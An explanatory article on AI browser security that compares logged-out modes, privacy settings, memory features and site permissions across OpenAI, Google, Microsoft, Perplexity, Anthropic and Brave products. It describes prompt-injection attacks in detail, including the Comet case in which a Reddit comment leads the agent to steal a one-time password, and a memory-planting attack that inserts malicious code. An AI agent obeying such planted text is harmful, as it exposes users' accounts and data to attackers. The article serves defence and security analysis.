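# Security practices for AI browsers: logged-out modes, privacy settings, real-time monitoring and their limits

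## What is an AI browser, and how can a web page take control of it?

An AI browser is a web browser, or an extension to one, in which a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) can read pages and act on them for the user. For example, a user can ask it in plain language to book a flight for next Friday, and it will open pages on the airline's site and fill in the forms without the user having to click through them. By 2026, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and Anthropic had all released AI browsers or extensions.

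The same ability creates a security problem that older browsers did not have. Web pages contain text that strangers wrote, and the model has to read it to do its work. If that text includes instructions, the model may follow them, possibly while it has access to the user's mail or bank account. Developers have responded with modes that keep the agent out of the user's accounts, privacy settings, software that scans pages for attacks, and pauses in which the user must approve a purchase.

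### How a browser agent works

An AI browser relies on a browser agent, which is a language model combined with software that lets it click, type and navigate. The model takes in text and images and produces text, so the software has to convert each web page into text or images for the model, then convert the model's output into actions such as clicks.

*Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) compares several ways to do the first conversion, drawing on a year spent running a commercial agent. A screenshot is closest to what a person sees, but models often miss small targets in it, such as the day cells of a calendar. The page's underlying code is complete but very long; one box for entering a weight took more than 100 lines. The third option is the accessibility tree, a stripped-down outline of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. It describes the same box in a few lines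 that give a reference number, a role ("textbox") and a label. Vardanyan's agent works mainly from the tree and takes a screenshot when the tree isn't enough.

The model then outputs a command from a fixed list, such as clicking element 39, typing certain words into it, or going to a certain address. The software finds the element with that number, performs the action, and sends the model a new snapshot of the page. This cycle repeats until the task is finished. Vardanyan's software also numbers the snapshots, so that a command fails harmlessly if the page has changed since the snapshot was taken, for example if a "Delete" button has replaced "Cancel". Ordinary code performs this check, so it works regardless of what the model outputs.

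Google's version, called auto browse, works the same way. Jacobs reports in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"* that Chrome opens dedicated tabs for the agent, simulates a mouse and keyboard in them, and streams the page interactions to Google's servers, where Gemini models process them. Because the agent acts through the user's browser, its activity appears to the website as the user's.

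### Sessions, and the rule that keeps websites apart

That last point depends on cookies. The web's basic protocol treats every request for a page separately, so a site needs a way to tell that the person opening a message is the one who typed the password a minute ago. When a user signs in, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and sends back with each later request. The signed-in state that the site recognises by this cookie is called a session. Anyone who holds the cookie can often pass for the user without knowing the password. For this reason, when OpenAI closed its own browser, it warned people in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* to handle exported cookie and session files as sensitive data. An agent that works inside the user's browser doesn't need to steal a cookie, because the browser attaches the right one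 to the agent's requests, just as it does to the user's.

Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which prevents content from one origin (roughly, one website) from reading or interacting with content from another. A script on a recipe site therefore cannot read the mail open in the next tab.

The same-origin policy restricts the code inside web pages. It doesn't restrict users, who can read a figure off a bank statement and type it into a forum, and a browser agent has the same freedom. The agent can read a page on one site, keep what it found in the model's working text, and type it into a form on another. The browser has nothing to block because no script has crossed from one origin to another.

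In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven AI browsers and found that they differ widely in what they let the agent reach. In the least restrictive ones, a malicious site that managed to plant instructions in the agent could use it to bypass the same-origin policy and steal content from other sites. The study did not measure how often such attacks succeed. The least risky browser, Firefox AI Mode, also had the most limited capabilities, according to the University of Washington, where both researchers work. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes one of the competing browsers, paid for part of the study.

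Security firm Trail of Bits reached a similar diagnosis after demonstrating data theft and what it calls session confusion in products it did not name. The firm's *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to the agents themselves. However, a strict version would forbid much of what people want agents to do. For example, comparing hotel prices on two sites requires carrying data from one origin to the other.

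### Prompt injection, and what happened with Comet

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content the agent reads to make it serve the attacker instead of the user. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's text as one sequence of words, and nothing in those words reliably marks which ones the model should obey. Conventional software keeps commands and data separate, but a language model has no such separation, though training may give it a tendency to behave as if it did.

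On 20 August 2025 Brave, which makes a privacy-focused browser, published an account of a flaw in Comet, the AI browser of the search company Perplexity. This case made the problem widely known. In the demonstration that Chaikin and Sahib describe in *Agentic Browser Security*, the user only opened a post on the discussion site Reddit and clicked a button to have Comet summarise it. A comment under the post contained planted instructions, which the agent followed. It opened the user's Perplexity account page, read the email address there, and started a sign-in that caused Perplexity to send a one-time password. It then read the password in Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and posted both the address and the password as a reply to the Reddit comment. Anyone who read that reply in time could take over the account.

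The attacker put the instructions in a Reddit comment, which any member of the public can post, without breaking into Reddit or Gmail. The user had asked only for a summary. Perplexity had not built the button for signing in to things, but whenever someone pressed it, the agent behind it had its full set of abilities and all of the user's sessions.

Brave had a commercial interest in the finding, since it was building a competing agent and found the flaw while comparing its design with others. But Perplexity's response supports the finding, because the company acknowledged the report within two days and shipped a fix. Chaikin and Sahib retested a day later and found the fix incomplete. On 13 August the flaw appeared to them to be patched, but after publication they added a note that Perplexity still had not fully blocked this kind of attack.

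What a demonstration like this cannot supply is a frequency. For that, testers use the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of tasks, in which the attacker's goal is reached. The two versions can differ enormously. Suppose an attack works on 1 per cent of attempts. If attempts were independent of one another, an attacker with 100 of them would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows why a rate means little until one knows what was counted. It also explains why Vardanyan regards even a 1 per cent rate as unacceptable for an agent with full access to someone's banking, email and work systems. (He argues for narrow agents fenced in by code, which is also the approach his company takes.)

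Few people in the industry expect the rate to reach zero. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection is unlikely to disappear completely and has compared it to scams. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that it may never be fully mitigated. Both statements appear in Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks*. If they are right, some attacks will succeed, and the harm will depend largely on what the agent is able to do.

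### What an attacker needs

For the Comet attack to work, the agent had to read something the attacker wrote, have access to something worth stealing, and be able to act on it or send it out. If any one of these conditions had been missing, the account would have been safe. Most protections on the market target only one of them, so it helps to know which one a given protection targets.

Some protections try to stop the model from following instructions planted in web pages. Developers train their models to ignore such instructions, and they run detectors, which are models or filters that judge whether a page contains a prompt injection. Chaikin and Sahib also want the browser to label page text as untrusted before it reaches the model. These measures make planted instructions less likely to work, but they don't limit what the agent can do if it is fooled.

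Limiting what the agent can access can protect the user even when a web page fools the model. If the user in Brave's demonstration had been signed out of Gmail, the agent could not have read the one-time password. Logged-out mode follows this reasoning by having the agent work without the user's existing cookies and sign-ins. For the same reason, Chaikin and Sahib propose separating agentic browsing from regular browsing, so that clicking a summary button does not start an agent with full powers. These measures do not require anyone to recognise an attack, but they make the agent less useful, since an agent without the user's sessions cannot sort the user's mail.

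The last group of protections applies to the agent's actions. A confirmation request, in which the agent asks the user to approve a consequential step, could have stopped the agent from posting the reply on Reddit. OpenAI's Watch Mode, which requires the user to keep watching while the agent works on a sensitive site, could also have stopped it if Reddit had counted as sensitive and the user had reacted quickly enough. Brave's engineers also suggest checking each proposed action against the user's original request. Posting a password, for example, does not fit a request to summarise a discussion. Hard limits, which are restrictions that ordinary code enforces, can apply to either the agent's actions or its access. Vardanyan's example is software that refuses to click anything labelled "refund" or "delete" without explicit confirmation.

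An attacker needs less to do damage than to steal data, because damage doesn't require any data to leave the browser. A protection that only watches for outgoing data would therefore miss a fraudulent purchase or a deleted file.

### The products in late 2026

Google launched auto browse, a Gemini feature in Chrome, on 28 January 2026 as a preview for subscribers to its two more expensive AI plans in the United States. Android Central's *The latest Gemini feature in Chrome lets the AI browse the internet* reported at the time that, with the user's permission, the feature can use Chrome's password manager to sign in to sites. It reached Android phones in the United States in August, with protections against prompt injection and confirmation requests before certain sensitive actions, according to Sood (2026) in *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*. In December Google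 extended it to the cheaper AI Plus plan, in the United States and India only, according to McNeal (2026) in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*.

**Edge with Copilot.** Microsoft retired the separate Copilot Mode in May 2026 and moved its features into Edge itself. Copilot can read all open tabs if the user permits it. The agent that acts on pages became Browse with Copilot, which was available only to Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers in the United States, according to Microsoft's *New updates to Edge across desktop and mobile* (2026). In November, Microsoft made a different product for companies, agentic browsing through Copilot Cowork, generally available in Edge for Business. Copilot Cowork hands control back to the user whenever a site requires a login or a payment, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft EdgeにAIエージェントの新機能、複数サイトにまたがる作業を自動化* (2026).

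Perplexity's Comet browser runs on Windows, macOS, Android, iPhone and iPad. Its assistant can book hotels, send emails and complete purchases (Shrivastava, *Perplexity's Comet browser arrives on Apple iPad with multi-window feature*). On Apple's mobile devices, the agent works in a virtual browser in the cloud, and Punto Informatico's *Perplexity Comet* reports that the app sends the user's cookies there, with permission. Moving the agent off the device therefore does little to reduce its access, because the cookies carry the user's logged-in sessions. In September 2026, Perplexity began requiring what it calls Computer credits for browser control, which annoyed paying subscribers, according to Cubbins (2026) in *Perplexity just gave paying Comet subscribers another huge reason*.

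Anthropic doesn't sell a browser, but its Claude extension for Chrome works inside the user's existing sessions, which makes its access a particular concern. Brave was still developing the ability of its assistant, Leo, to act on pages when it published the Comet flaw in August 2025.

**ChatGPT after Atlas.** OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, the browser that made logged-out mode known, in October 2025. It only ever ran on macOS. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August. Its replacements include a browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app, which can sign in to accounts and download files, and a separate cloud browser on OpenAI's servers, which lets agents complete tasks remotely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). The third replacement is a ChatGPT extension for Chrome. James Sun of OpenAI said that getting people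 to switch browsers had proved much harder than adding features to the one they already used, and he ruled out an exact copy of Atlas inside the app, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. A protection that OpenAI documented for Atlas may therefore work differently in its successors or be missing from them.

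## What does logged-out mode take away from an attacker?

In the Comet attack, the agent could get into the user's Gmail account because the user had already signed in. Logged-out mode removes that access. The agent can still open public pages and read whatever strangers have written there, including planted instructions, but it is not signed in to any site.

### How the mode worked in Atlas

Atlas offered two settings for agent mode, which let ChatGPT click and type. In logged-in mode, the agent could use any site where the user had already signed in. In logged-out mode, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, the agent used no existing cookies and could not access the user's accounts without specific approval.

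When the agent went to Gmail without the user's cookie, Gmail had no way to identify the user. *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT's Atlas Browser*, by Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, reports that the agent landed on the login page. If the task needed the mailbox, the user had to decide whether to sign in. Signing in gave the agent a new session on Gmail but left it logged out of every other site.

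When agent mode launched, OpenAI also barred the agent from accessing saved passwords or autofill data, according to the *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes. Otherwise, a deceived agent might have bypassed logged-out mode by signing itself back in at the login page.

Atlas also had incognito windows, which are easy to confuse with logged-out mode. An incognito window signed the user out of ChatGPT, so chats weren't saved to the account, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas* guide to data controls. Logged-out mode kept the agent out of the user's accounts on other websites.

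### One malicious email, three levels of access

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical example that shows what logged-out mode can and can't do. An attacker emails the user a message with planted instructions to forward sensitive tax documents to the attacker's address. Later, the user asks the agent to summarise the key points of the unread emails. Suppose some of the tax documents are attachments in the mailbox and the rest are in an online storage account with a different company.

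If the user is signed in everywhere, the agent reads the malicious email while working. If it follows the email's instructions, it can search the mailbox and the storage account and send what it finds. It could also do things unrelated to tax, since it has access to the user's other sessions.

If the agent is signed out, it never sees the email, so the attack fails. The task fails too, because the agent can't summarise a mailbox it can't open. Logged-out mode is more useful when the attack needs an account and the task doesn't. For example, the user might ask for a comparison of tax software, and the attacker might plant the same instructions in a product review. If the agent obeyed them and went to the user's mail, it would find only a login page, and the user could still get the comparison.

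If the user signs in only to the mail site, the agent can write the summary but can't reach the storage account. The attack can still work on documents attached to emails, because the mailbox contains the attacker's message, those documents and a way to send them out.

The number of signed-in sites can also understate how much access the user has given. A single Google sign-in opens Gmail and Google's online storage. Access to a mailbox can let the agent into accounts it was never signed in to, because many sites send password resets by email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for an earlier product, warns of a malicious comment that gets the agent to fetch a reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's website.

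An attacker can also gain access that outlasts the task. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested whether planted text could make browser agents authorise access that was not part of the user's task. Without a defence, the agents completed the authorising step in every attack run of the main evaluation. The paper also describes WASP, an earlier benchmark in which the attacker's goals include adding an access token or a new collaborator on GitLab, a system for storing code. A collaborator added by the agent can keep access after the user signs out, so even a brief sign-in to one site can lead to lasting damage.

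### What stays exposed when the agent is signed out

Logged-out mode doesn't protect private data in the user's own request. Trail of Bits treats the conversation with the agent as a separate zone from the websites the user visits, because private data can collect there too. If a user types a passport number so that the agent can fill in a visa form, the agent has that number even when it is logged out, and it can send it out. Zenity Labs points out that attackers who target other kinds of AI agents must find a way to get data out, whereas a browser is built to send requests to any address on the web.

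Logged-out mode doesn't stop attacks that need no access to the user's accounts. When Atlas launched, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said an attacker's goal could be as simple as biasing the agent's opinion while it shops. Signing out doesn't prevent this, because the agent can still read public product reviews and the user may buy the product on its false recommendation. An agent also doesn't need an account to send a message through a company's public contact form.

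Accounts the user signs in to during the task are still exposed. An agent that starts signed out will meet more login pages, and some may be fake. *The Agent Clicks Approve* cites work in which planted text presented a login as a necessary step, and agents submitted the user's credentials to the attacker's page. This can happen only if the agent has the credentials, which is a good reason never to type a password into the conversation.

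It is less clear whether the agent could still use saved memories in Atlas's logged-out mode. At launch, OpenAI said that agent mode could not read or write ChatGPT memories, the facts that ChatGPT keeps from earlier chats. But OpenAI said on its help page that the agent could use browser memories, which are notes on the user's browsing, if the user had turned them on. Neither page describes a different rule for logged-out mode.

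Zenity Labs planted a memory in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation and found that it influenced Atlas's answer to a harmless question. It's unclear from the account whether agent mode was on, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI. In *ChatGPT Tainted Memories*, written for the browser-security company LayerX, Paz (2025) reported that a malicious page could alter a user's saved memories through the user's own ChatGPT session. He considered Atlas users especially exposed because Atlas signed them in to ChatGPT by default. He didn't test logged-out mode, but it might not have helped, since the attack used the user's session rather than the agent's.

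### Giving the agent a browser of its own

Brave took a related approach when it released a browser agent for testing in December 2025. The agent works only in a separate profile with its own stored data and cannot access the main profile's cookies, according to Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025). Brave explains in its announcement that this separation limits the harm if other defences fail and someone manipulates the model into a dangerous action. The feature has been available in all of Brave's release channels since May 2026, though users must first turn on an experimental setting.

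A separate profile can lose its advantage over time. It starts with no sign-ins, but Brave keeps the profile and its data after the user closes the window. If someone signs in to a shop one week and a mail account the next, the agent can use both accounts. The user can prevent this by clearing the profile's data. The agent can also draw on the memories of Brave's assistant if the user has enabled them, even in a separate profile.

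A cloud browser runs the agent on the provider's computers. This keeps it away from the cookies on the user's device unless the provider copies them across, as Perplexity does for Comet on Apple's mobile devices. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of deployed agents, found no documented sandboxing or containment for Comet beyond its measures against prompt injection.

### What replaced the mode after Atlas

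According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*, Atlas no longer receives updates. OpenAI's instructions for Atlas's three replacements don't describe a switch called logged-out mode. Users now control the agent's access largely by choosing which browser it works in.

The nearest equivalent is the browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *In-app browser* described an early version in May 2026 that couldn't sign in to websites, so the agent was always logged out. By July, the browser could sign in. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the browser keeps its own cookies and doesn't use the user's Chrome profile, and the user signs in when a site asks. It also supports autofill and password management, which were off limits to the agent in Atlas. When a task needs an account, ChatGPT may suggest switching to Chrome, where the user might already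 be signed in. That saves the user a step but gives the agent more access than signing in to one site would.

The cloud browser also moved towards allowing sign-in. The July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* ruled out signing in and making payments, and tasks that required either stopped. OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*.

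OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the current design. When ChatGPT reaches a login page, it pauses, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user then sees a secure form. The username and password go straight to the remote browser, so the model that runs the agent never sees them. But the session stays on OpenAI's computer until it expires or the user clears it, and the agent can use it in later tasks. If a user signs in to a utility account in September, the agent might still have access to that account in October, when the task is to find a restaurant. By default, ChatGPT asks before it visits a new website, which gives the user another chance to stop it.

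Connected apps, which let ChatGPT reach a service such as Gmail without opening its website, can undo much of the benefit of a signed-out browser. OpenAI says that ChatGPT may use an app and the cloud browser in the same task, for instance to track a package with details from a connected email account. The agent can then read the user's mail even though its browser isn't signed in to the email account. If the malicious email about tax documents is in that mailbox, the agent may well read it. Whether it could forward the documents would depend on what the app allows. Anyone who wants a task to run without access to accounts therefore has to check the connected apps as well as the cookies.

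The Chrome extension is closer to Atlas's logged-in setting. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes it as a tool for tasks that need the user's signed-in browser, and recommends the in-app browser for public pages. The extension asks before it uses each new website, and the user can allow the site for one conversation, allow it permanently or refuse. Unlike signing in site by site, this leaves the user's bank session in the browser, and a permission list keeps the agent away from it. OpenAI marks the setting that turns off these questions as an elevated risk. Since the extension runs in the Chrome profile where the user installs it, a cautious user could install it in a separate profile with very few sign-ins.

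Anthropic offers a similar choice between its Chrome extension and a separate browser in the Claude desktop app. The separate browser starts without the user's sign-ins but offers to import cookies from their normal browser. Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork* explains that users choose which sites to import, with every site selected by default. Banking, email and sign-in providers are labelled and listed first, which makes the riskiest choices easy to see, but a user who accepts the defaults gives the agent every session on the list. Anthropic strongly advises against using either option for financial accounts or medical information.

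### OpenAI's advice, and the case against relying on it

*Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) quotes an October 2025 post in which Stuckey recommended logged-out mode for any task that didn't require action within the user's accounts. He thought logged-in mode was best for well-defined actions on very trusted sites. For example, he considered adding ingredients to a shopping cart generally safer than asking the agent to review emails and take whatever actions were needed. OpenAI's December post repeated this advice and added a middle option of signing in only to the sites the task required.

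The advice on logged-out mode is sound, but "very trusted sites" is a harder standard to apply. Most people trust their mail provider, but anyone can send them an email, and OpenAI's own tax example starts with one. It seems safer to ask who can write the text the agent will read. By that test, a shop's checkout page is usually safer than a mailbox, even if both companies are equally reputable.

Narrow instructions have limits too. OpenAI says they make attacks harder but don't eliminate the risk. In its own demonstration, a user asked the agent only to draft an out-of-office reply. It's hard to see how the user could have made the request much narrower, but the agent came across a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI found this attack with an automated system it had built to look for such weaknesses, and used the result to strengthen Atlas.

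Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, called logged-out mode "very smart" and said he regularly used the same arrangement with coding agents. He objected to making users choose between the modes, arguing that the logged-in setting leaves security decisions to them and that this is an unfair burden on almost any user.

Zenity Labs made the same complaint and also found that the setting a user chose the first time became the default for later tasks. Someone who chose the logged-in setting once, perhaps to sort mail, would probably run most later tasks that way, including those that needed no account. A safer design would have started each task logged out and asked for access when a site required it.

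Asking users for permission more often may not help. Brave decided against asking site by site because, in its experience, repeated prompts with little context train people to ignore warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic do ask before the agent uses a new site. A separate profile avoids some of this problem because it keeps the agent away from existing sessions without prompting the user.

The larger problem is that many of the tasks people most want to delegate require an account. OpenAI's list of uses for the cloud browser includes comparing plans in a utility account and updating records in accounting software. A signed-out agent can do neither. OpenAI released both the in-app browser and the cloud browser without sign-in, then added it to each within months. The company hasn't said that users demanded this, but the change suggests that a permanently logged-out agent was too limited for the product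 it wanted to sell.

### The missing measurements

OpenAI does not appear to have published figures on how many Atlas users chose logged-out mode, or for what share of tasks. Without them, it's impossible to say how many people the mode protected in practice.

There also appears to be no published attack success rate for the same agent with the mode on and off. The result of such a comparison would depend heavily on which attacks the testers chose. Suppose the agent obeys the planted instructions half the time, so that 50 of 100 attempts succeed when the user is signed in. If 80 of the attempts need an existing session and the other 20 only try to change the answer, logged-out mode should cut the successes from 50 to about 10. If only 20 need a session, about 40 would still succeed, even though the agent is equally easy to fool in both cases. The comparison would be more useful if testers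 reported attacks on accounts separately from attacks on the answer or on what the user typed, and also counted how many of the user's tasks the signed-out agent could still complete.

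## What do the privacy settings protect, and from whom?

Logged-out mode keeps the agent out of the user's accounts, but if the provider has stored notes on what the user read last week, the agent may still have access to them. Privacy settings control what the provider stores and how it uses it. They address two separate risks, and users can easily mistake protection against one for protection against the other.

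The provider might keep a record of someone's browsing for longer than they expect, or train a model on it. An attacker might also take or misuse the record. Suppose a user reads about fertility clinics on Monday and asks the assistant to compare hotels on Thursday. One of the hotel reviews contains planted instructions to reveal information about the user. The attacker may get any note the assistant saved about the clinics, but can't get one that doesn't exist, even if the review fools the model completely.

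### Training on what the user browses

The training setting restricts only the provider. Atlas's "Include web browsing" setting, which was off by default, let OpenAI train its models on the content of pages the user visited. Even when it was on, OpenAI excluded pages whose owners had opted out of GPTBot, its web crawler.

Leaving "Include web browsing" off didn't keep all browsing content out of training. ChatGPT accounts also have a broader switch, "Improve the model for everyone", and when it was on, OpenAI could train on chats in Atlas, including any page the user had attached through the sidebar and any browser memories that had informed an answer. If a user left "Include web browsing" off but asked the sidebar to explain a clinic's price list, the list could still be used for training. To prevent that, the user had to turn off the broader switch as well. OpenAI doesn't train on content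 from Business and Enterprise customers.

The broader switch matters more now that Atlas is gone. With the Chrome extension, OpenAI stores whatever enters the model's context, such as page text, screenshots and summaries, rather than a separate, complete record of what the agent does. The account's ordinary data controls apply to that material. The same applies to the cloud browser. Anthropic has a comparable switch for its Chrome extension. Free, Pro and Max users can opt out of training by turning off "Help improve Claude", according to *Claude Browser Assistant FAQs*, published by the security vendor Magic Mirror Security rather than by Anthropic.

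None of these switches stops page content from leaving the computer. When the model runs on the provider's servers, as it does for Google's auto browse, the browser has to send the text there before the model can answer a question about it. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) audited the ten most popular search-based AI assistants in Chrome's extension store for tracking and profiling. The researchers chose this type because it combines a generative model with continued access to everything a user browses. They list Perplexity's extension, which is separate from Comet and had about 500,000 users at the time, as one that the user starts manually and that processes data on a server.

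Opting out of training does not hinder an attacker. The agent still reads the same hotel review on Thursday, with access to the same stored notes.

### Browser memories

Browser memories, Atlas's notes on the user's browsing, affect both risks. Users could turn them on during setup or later. As the user browsed, OpenAI's servers summarised the pages and used the summaries to update a list of memories. One of OpenAI's examples is a note that the user is planning a trip to Big Sur, with the names of the travel sites they consulted.

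OpenAI applied filters meant to keep identity numbers, passwords, addresses, medical records, bank details and other financial information out of its summaries. It did not summarise some kinds of site, such as adult sites. It said it deleted page contents as soon as it had summarised them, and the filtered summaries within seven days. The finished memories stayed with the user's account.

Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Atlas is a privacy minefield* reports that Lena Cohen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, found in a test that Atlas had saved a reference to sexual and reproductive health services through Planned Parenthood Direct, along with the name of a real doctor. Anyone who read the two notes together could guess a good deal about the user's health, even though OpenAI might argue that neither is a medical record, which is what its filters were designed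 to catch. A single test can't show how often the filters missed something, but this one shows that users couldn't rely on them to keep a medical matter private.

The surest protection was to keep memories off, or at least to turn them off before reading anything sensitive, so that there was no note for OpenAI to hold or an attacker to extract. But ChatGPT could then no longer use past browsing to improve its answers.

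The other controls gave less complete protection. Archiving a memory stopped ChatGPT from using it, which should have kept it out of an attacker's reach during a later task, but OpenAI still had it. With on-device summarising, an option on macOS 26, page contents weren't sent to OpenAI's servers to be summarised, but ChatGPT could still use the resulting memory later.

Codex, the OpenAI agent that operates the company's Chrome extension, can use relevant saved memories while it works in Chrome only when its memory setting is on. Atlas's agent mode had no access to ChatGPT memories at launch, so someone who moved from Atlas to the extension may have an agent that can use more information about them while it reads strangers' pages.

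### Instructions that wait in memory

An attacker can also use the assistant's memory to make planted instructions last. Instructions on a web page usually affect the model only while the page's text is in its context. If an attacker can get an instruction saved as a memory, it can take effect whenever the assistant uses that memory, possibly weeks later and during a task that involves no malicious page. The user would have little reason to connect the assistant's behavior to the earlier page.

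Researchers had demonstrated this with ChatGPT before Atlas existed. Schneier's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* describes a researcher who planted false memories in ChatGPT. A month later he demonstrated an attack that made the ChatGPT app for macOS send him a copy of everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT answered. The target only had to ask ChatGPT to open a malicious link once.

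In October 2025, within days of Atlas's launch, LayerX reported the flaw in ChatGPT's saved memories mentioned in the previous section. In the attack, a user who was signed in to ChatGPT followed a link to a malicious page, which made the browser send ChatGPT a request to save an instruction. The browser attached the user's cookie as usual, so ChatGPT treated the request as the user's own. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent every request of this kind, so websites need their own checks to recognise forged ones.

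The saved instruction took effect the next time the user asked ChatGPT for something relevant. In LayerX's demonstration, the user asked for help writing a program, and ChatGPT added code that would fetch more code from the attacker's server. ChatGPT also gave a warning. LayerX considered it easy to miss but acknowledged that ChatGPT might block some attempts. LayerX's head of security research was less cautious in The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025), saying that tainted memories could cause harm "without tripping meaningful safeguards".

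The first step used an ordinary web flaw to put the instruction into memory without relying on a model error, so training the model to ignore instructions in web pages would not have kept it out. The memory belonged to the ChatGPT account and carried over to the user's other browsers and computers, so someone who picked up the instruction at home could trigger it at work.

The flaw affected ChatGPT users in every browser, but LayerX argued that Atlas users were in more danger, partly because Atlas was poor at blocking malicious pages. LayerX tested Atlas against 103 real phishing pages and other web attacks, and Atlas let 97 through. In earlier runs of the test, Edge had stopped 53 per cent, Chrome 47 per cent and Comet 7 per cent. LayerX described Atlas users as "up to 90%" more exposed. By its own figures, Atlas let through about 78 per cent more attacks than Chrome and twice as many as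 Edge, so the 90 per cent figure is only a rough average.

That test measured how well each browser blocked known bad pages, not how often the memory attack worked, and LayerX gave no success rate for the attack. LayerX also sells browser security, and it withheld the technical details. Withholding them was responsible, but it means outsiders cannot check the result from the published account.

LayerX said it had reported the flaw to OpenAI, but it published no reply from the company. OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly confirmed a fix, though it may well have made one. Retiring Atlas would not have fixed the flaw, because it was in ChatGPT's account memory.

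Turning off browser memories in Atlas would not have helped, because ChatGPT's saved memories were separate and had their own control. The planted instruction stayed until the user found it in ChatGPT's settings and deleted it. OpenAI warns that a saved memory can outlast the chat it came from, so deleting the conversation may not remove the instruction. It makes sense to review saved memories occasionally and to turn memory off on an account that doesn't need it. Zenity Labs has shown a related attack through browsing history, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study of seven AI browsers also deals with stored instructions.

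### Choosing which pages the assistant may see

Atlas let ChatGPT read a site unless the user hid that site with a control in the address bar. ChatGPT couldn't view a hidden page and made no memories from it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*.

This reduced both risks for the hidden site. OpenAI received no page contents to summarise, and an attacker who fooled the assistant on another site had no stored notes from the hidden one to ask for. The model also didn't see any instructions planted on the hidden site. However, OpenAI described the control as being for on-page assistance and documented the agent's controls separately, so a user who hid their bank's site shouldn't have assumed that agent mode couldn't open it. Hiding a page also didn't affect the user's earlier chats about it.

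The control worked best for sites the user could name in advance, such as a bank or a patient portal. It was much less useful against planted instructions, because attackers can post on the sites people want the assistant to read. Hiding every site with public comments would have excluded most of the pages worth summarising.

OpenAI's newer products have lists of sites the agent may and may not visit. In the cloud browser, the user can have ChatGPT ask about every new site, let it check addresses itself and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or allow everything, which OpenAI advises against. A rule for one site overrides the general choice, so a user can block their bank and let ChatGPT decide about the rest. In Edge, a user who lets Copilot read all open tabs should probably close a tab showing their clinic's site before asking about hotels.

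These lists matter a great deal for the Chrome extension because Chrome grants it very wide access. The permissions that the user accepts at installation can include reading and changing data on all websites, and reading browsing history from every device signed in to the same Chrome account. OpenAI's software then narrows this access with its questions and site lists.

OpenAI treats browsing history as an elevated risk. The history can contain search terms and the addresses of a company's internal pages, and once the agent reads it, a malicious page may get the agent to copy it somewhere else. The extension requires approval each time it uses history, each approval covers only that request, and users can't allow access permanently. This is sensible because approving access for one harmless task doesn't expose the history in every later task. A user might reasonably approve access to find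 a page they saw yesterday, but there is rarely a good reason to approve it for a hotel comparison.

### Private windows and deletion

When the user closed an incognito window in Atlas, the browser discarded the history, cookies and form entries from the computer. The window also signed the user out of ChatGPT, so it created no memories. If the user had read about the clinics in an incognito window, Thursday's attacker would have found no note about them. Being signed out should also have stopped LayerX's attack, which relied on the user's ChatGPT session, unless the user signed back in.

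An incognito window offered less privacy from OpenAI and others than the name suggests. OpenAI kept signed-out chats for 30 days, separately from the account, to check for abuse. An employer or internet provider might still see which sites the user visited. Incognito mode also couldn't make a malicious page harmless while it was open. If the user asked ChatGPT about the page, the model would still read any instructions planted there, and would also have whatever the user had typed into the chat.

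Users can delete information after it has been saved, but they have to delete the right records. In Atlas, deleting web history also deleted the browser memories that came from it, though not necessarily right away. Deleting all chats left browser memories and cookies in place. A user who had read about a clinic and then asked ChatGPT about it might have had a history entry, a browser memory and a chat about it. Deleting only the chats would have left the history entry and the memory.

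Cookies are often the most important data to clear to guard against an attacker, because deleting a site's cookie shuts the agent out of the whole account, while deleting a memory removes only one fact. The browser in the ChatGPT desktop app lets users clear cookies and history. In the cloud browser, they can clear the data for a single site, which would end the lingering utility-account session from the previous section without signing them out everywhere else.

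Former Atlas users may still have data to delete. OpenAI says they shouldn't assume that uninstalling Atlas or changing ChatGPT's memory settings deletes Atlas browser memories and cookies, and it directs requests about this data to its Privacy Portal. People who stopped using Atlas when it closed could easily overlook this data because they can no longer open the browser to see what it saved.

### From browser history to computer history

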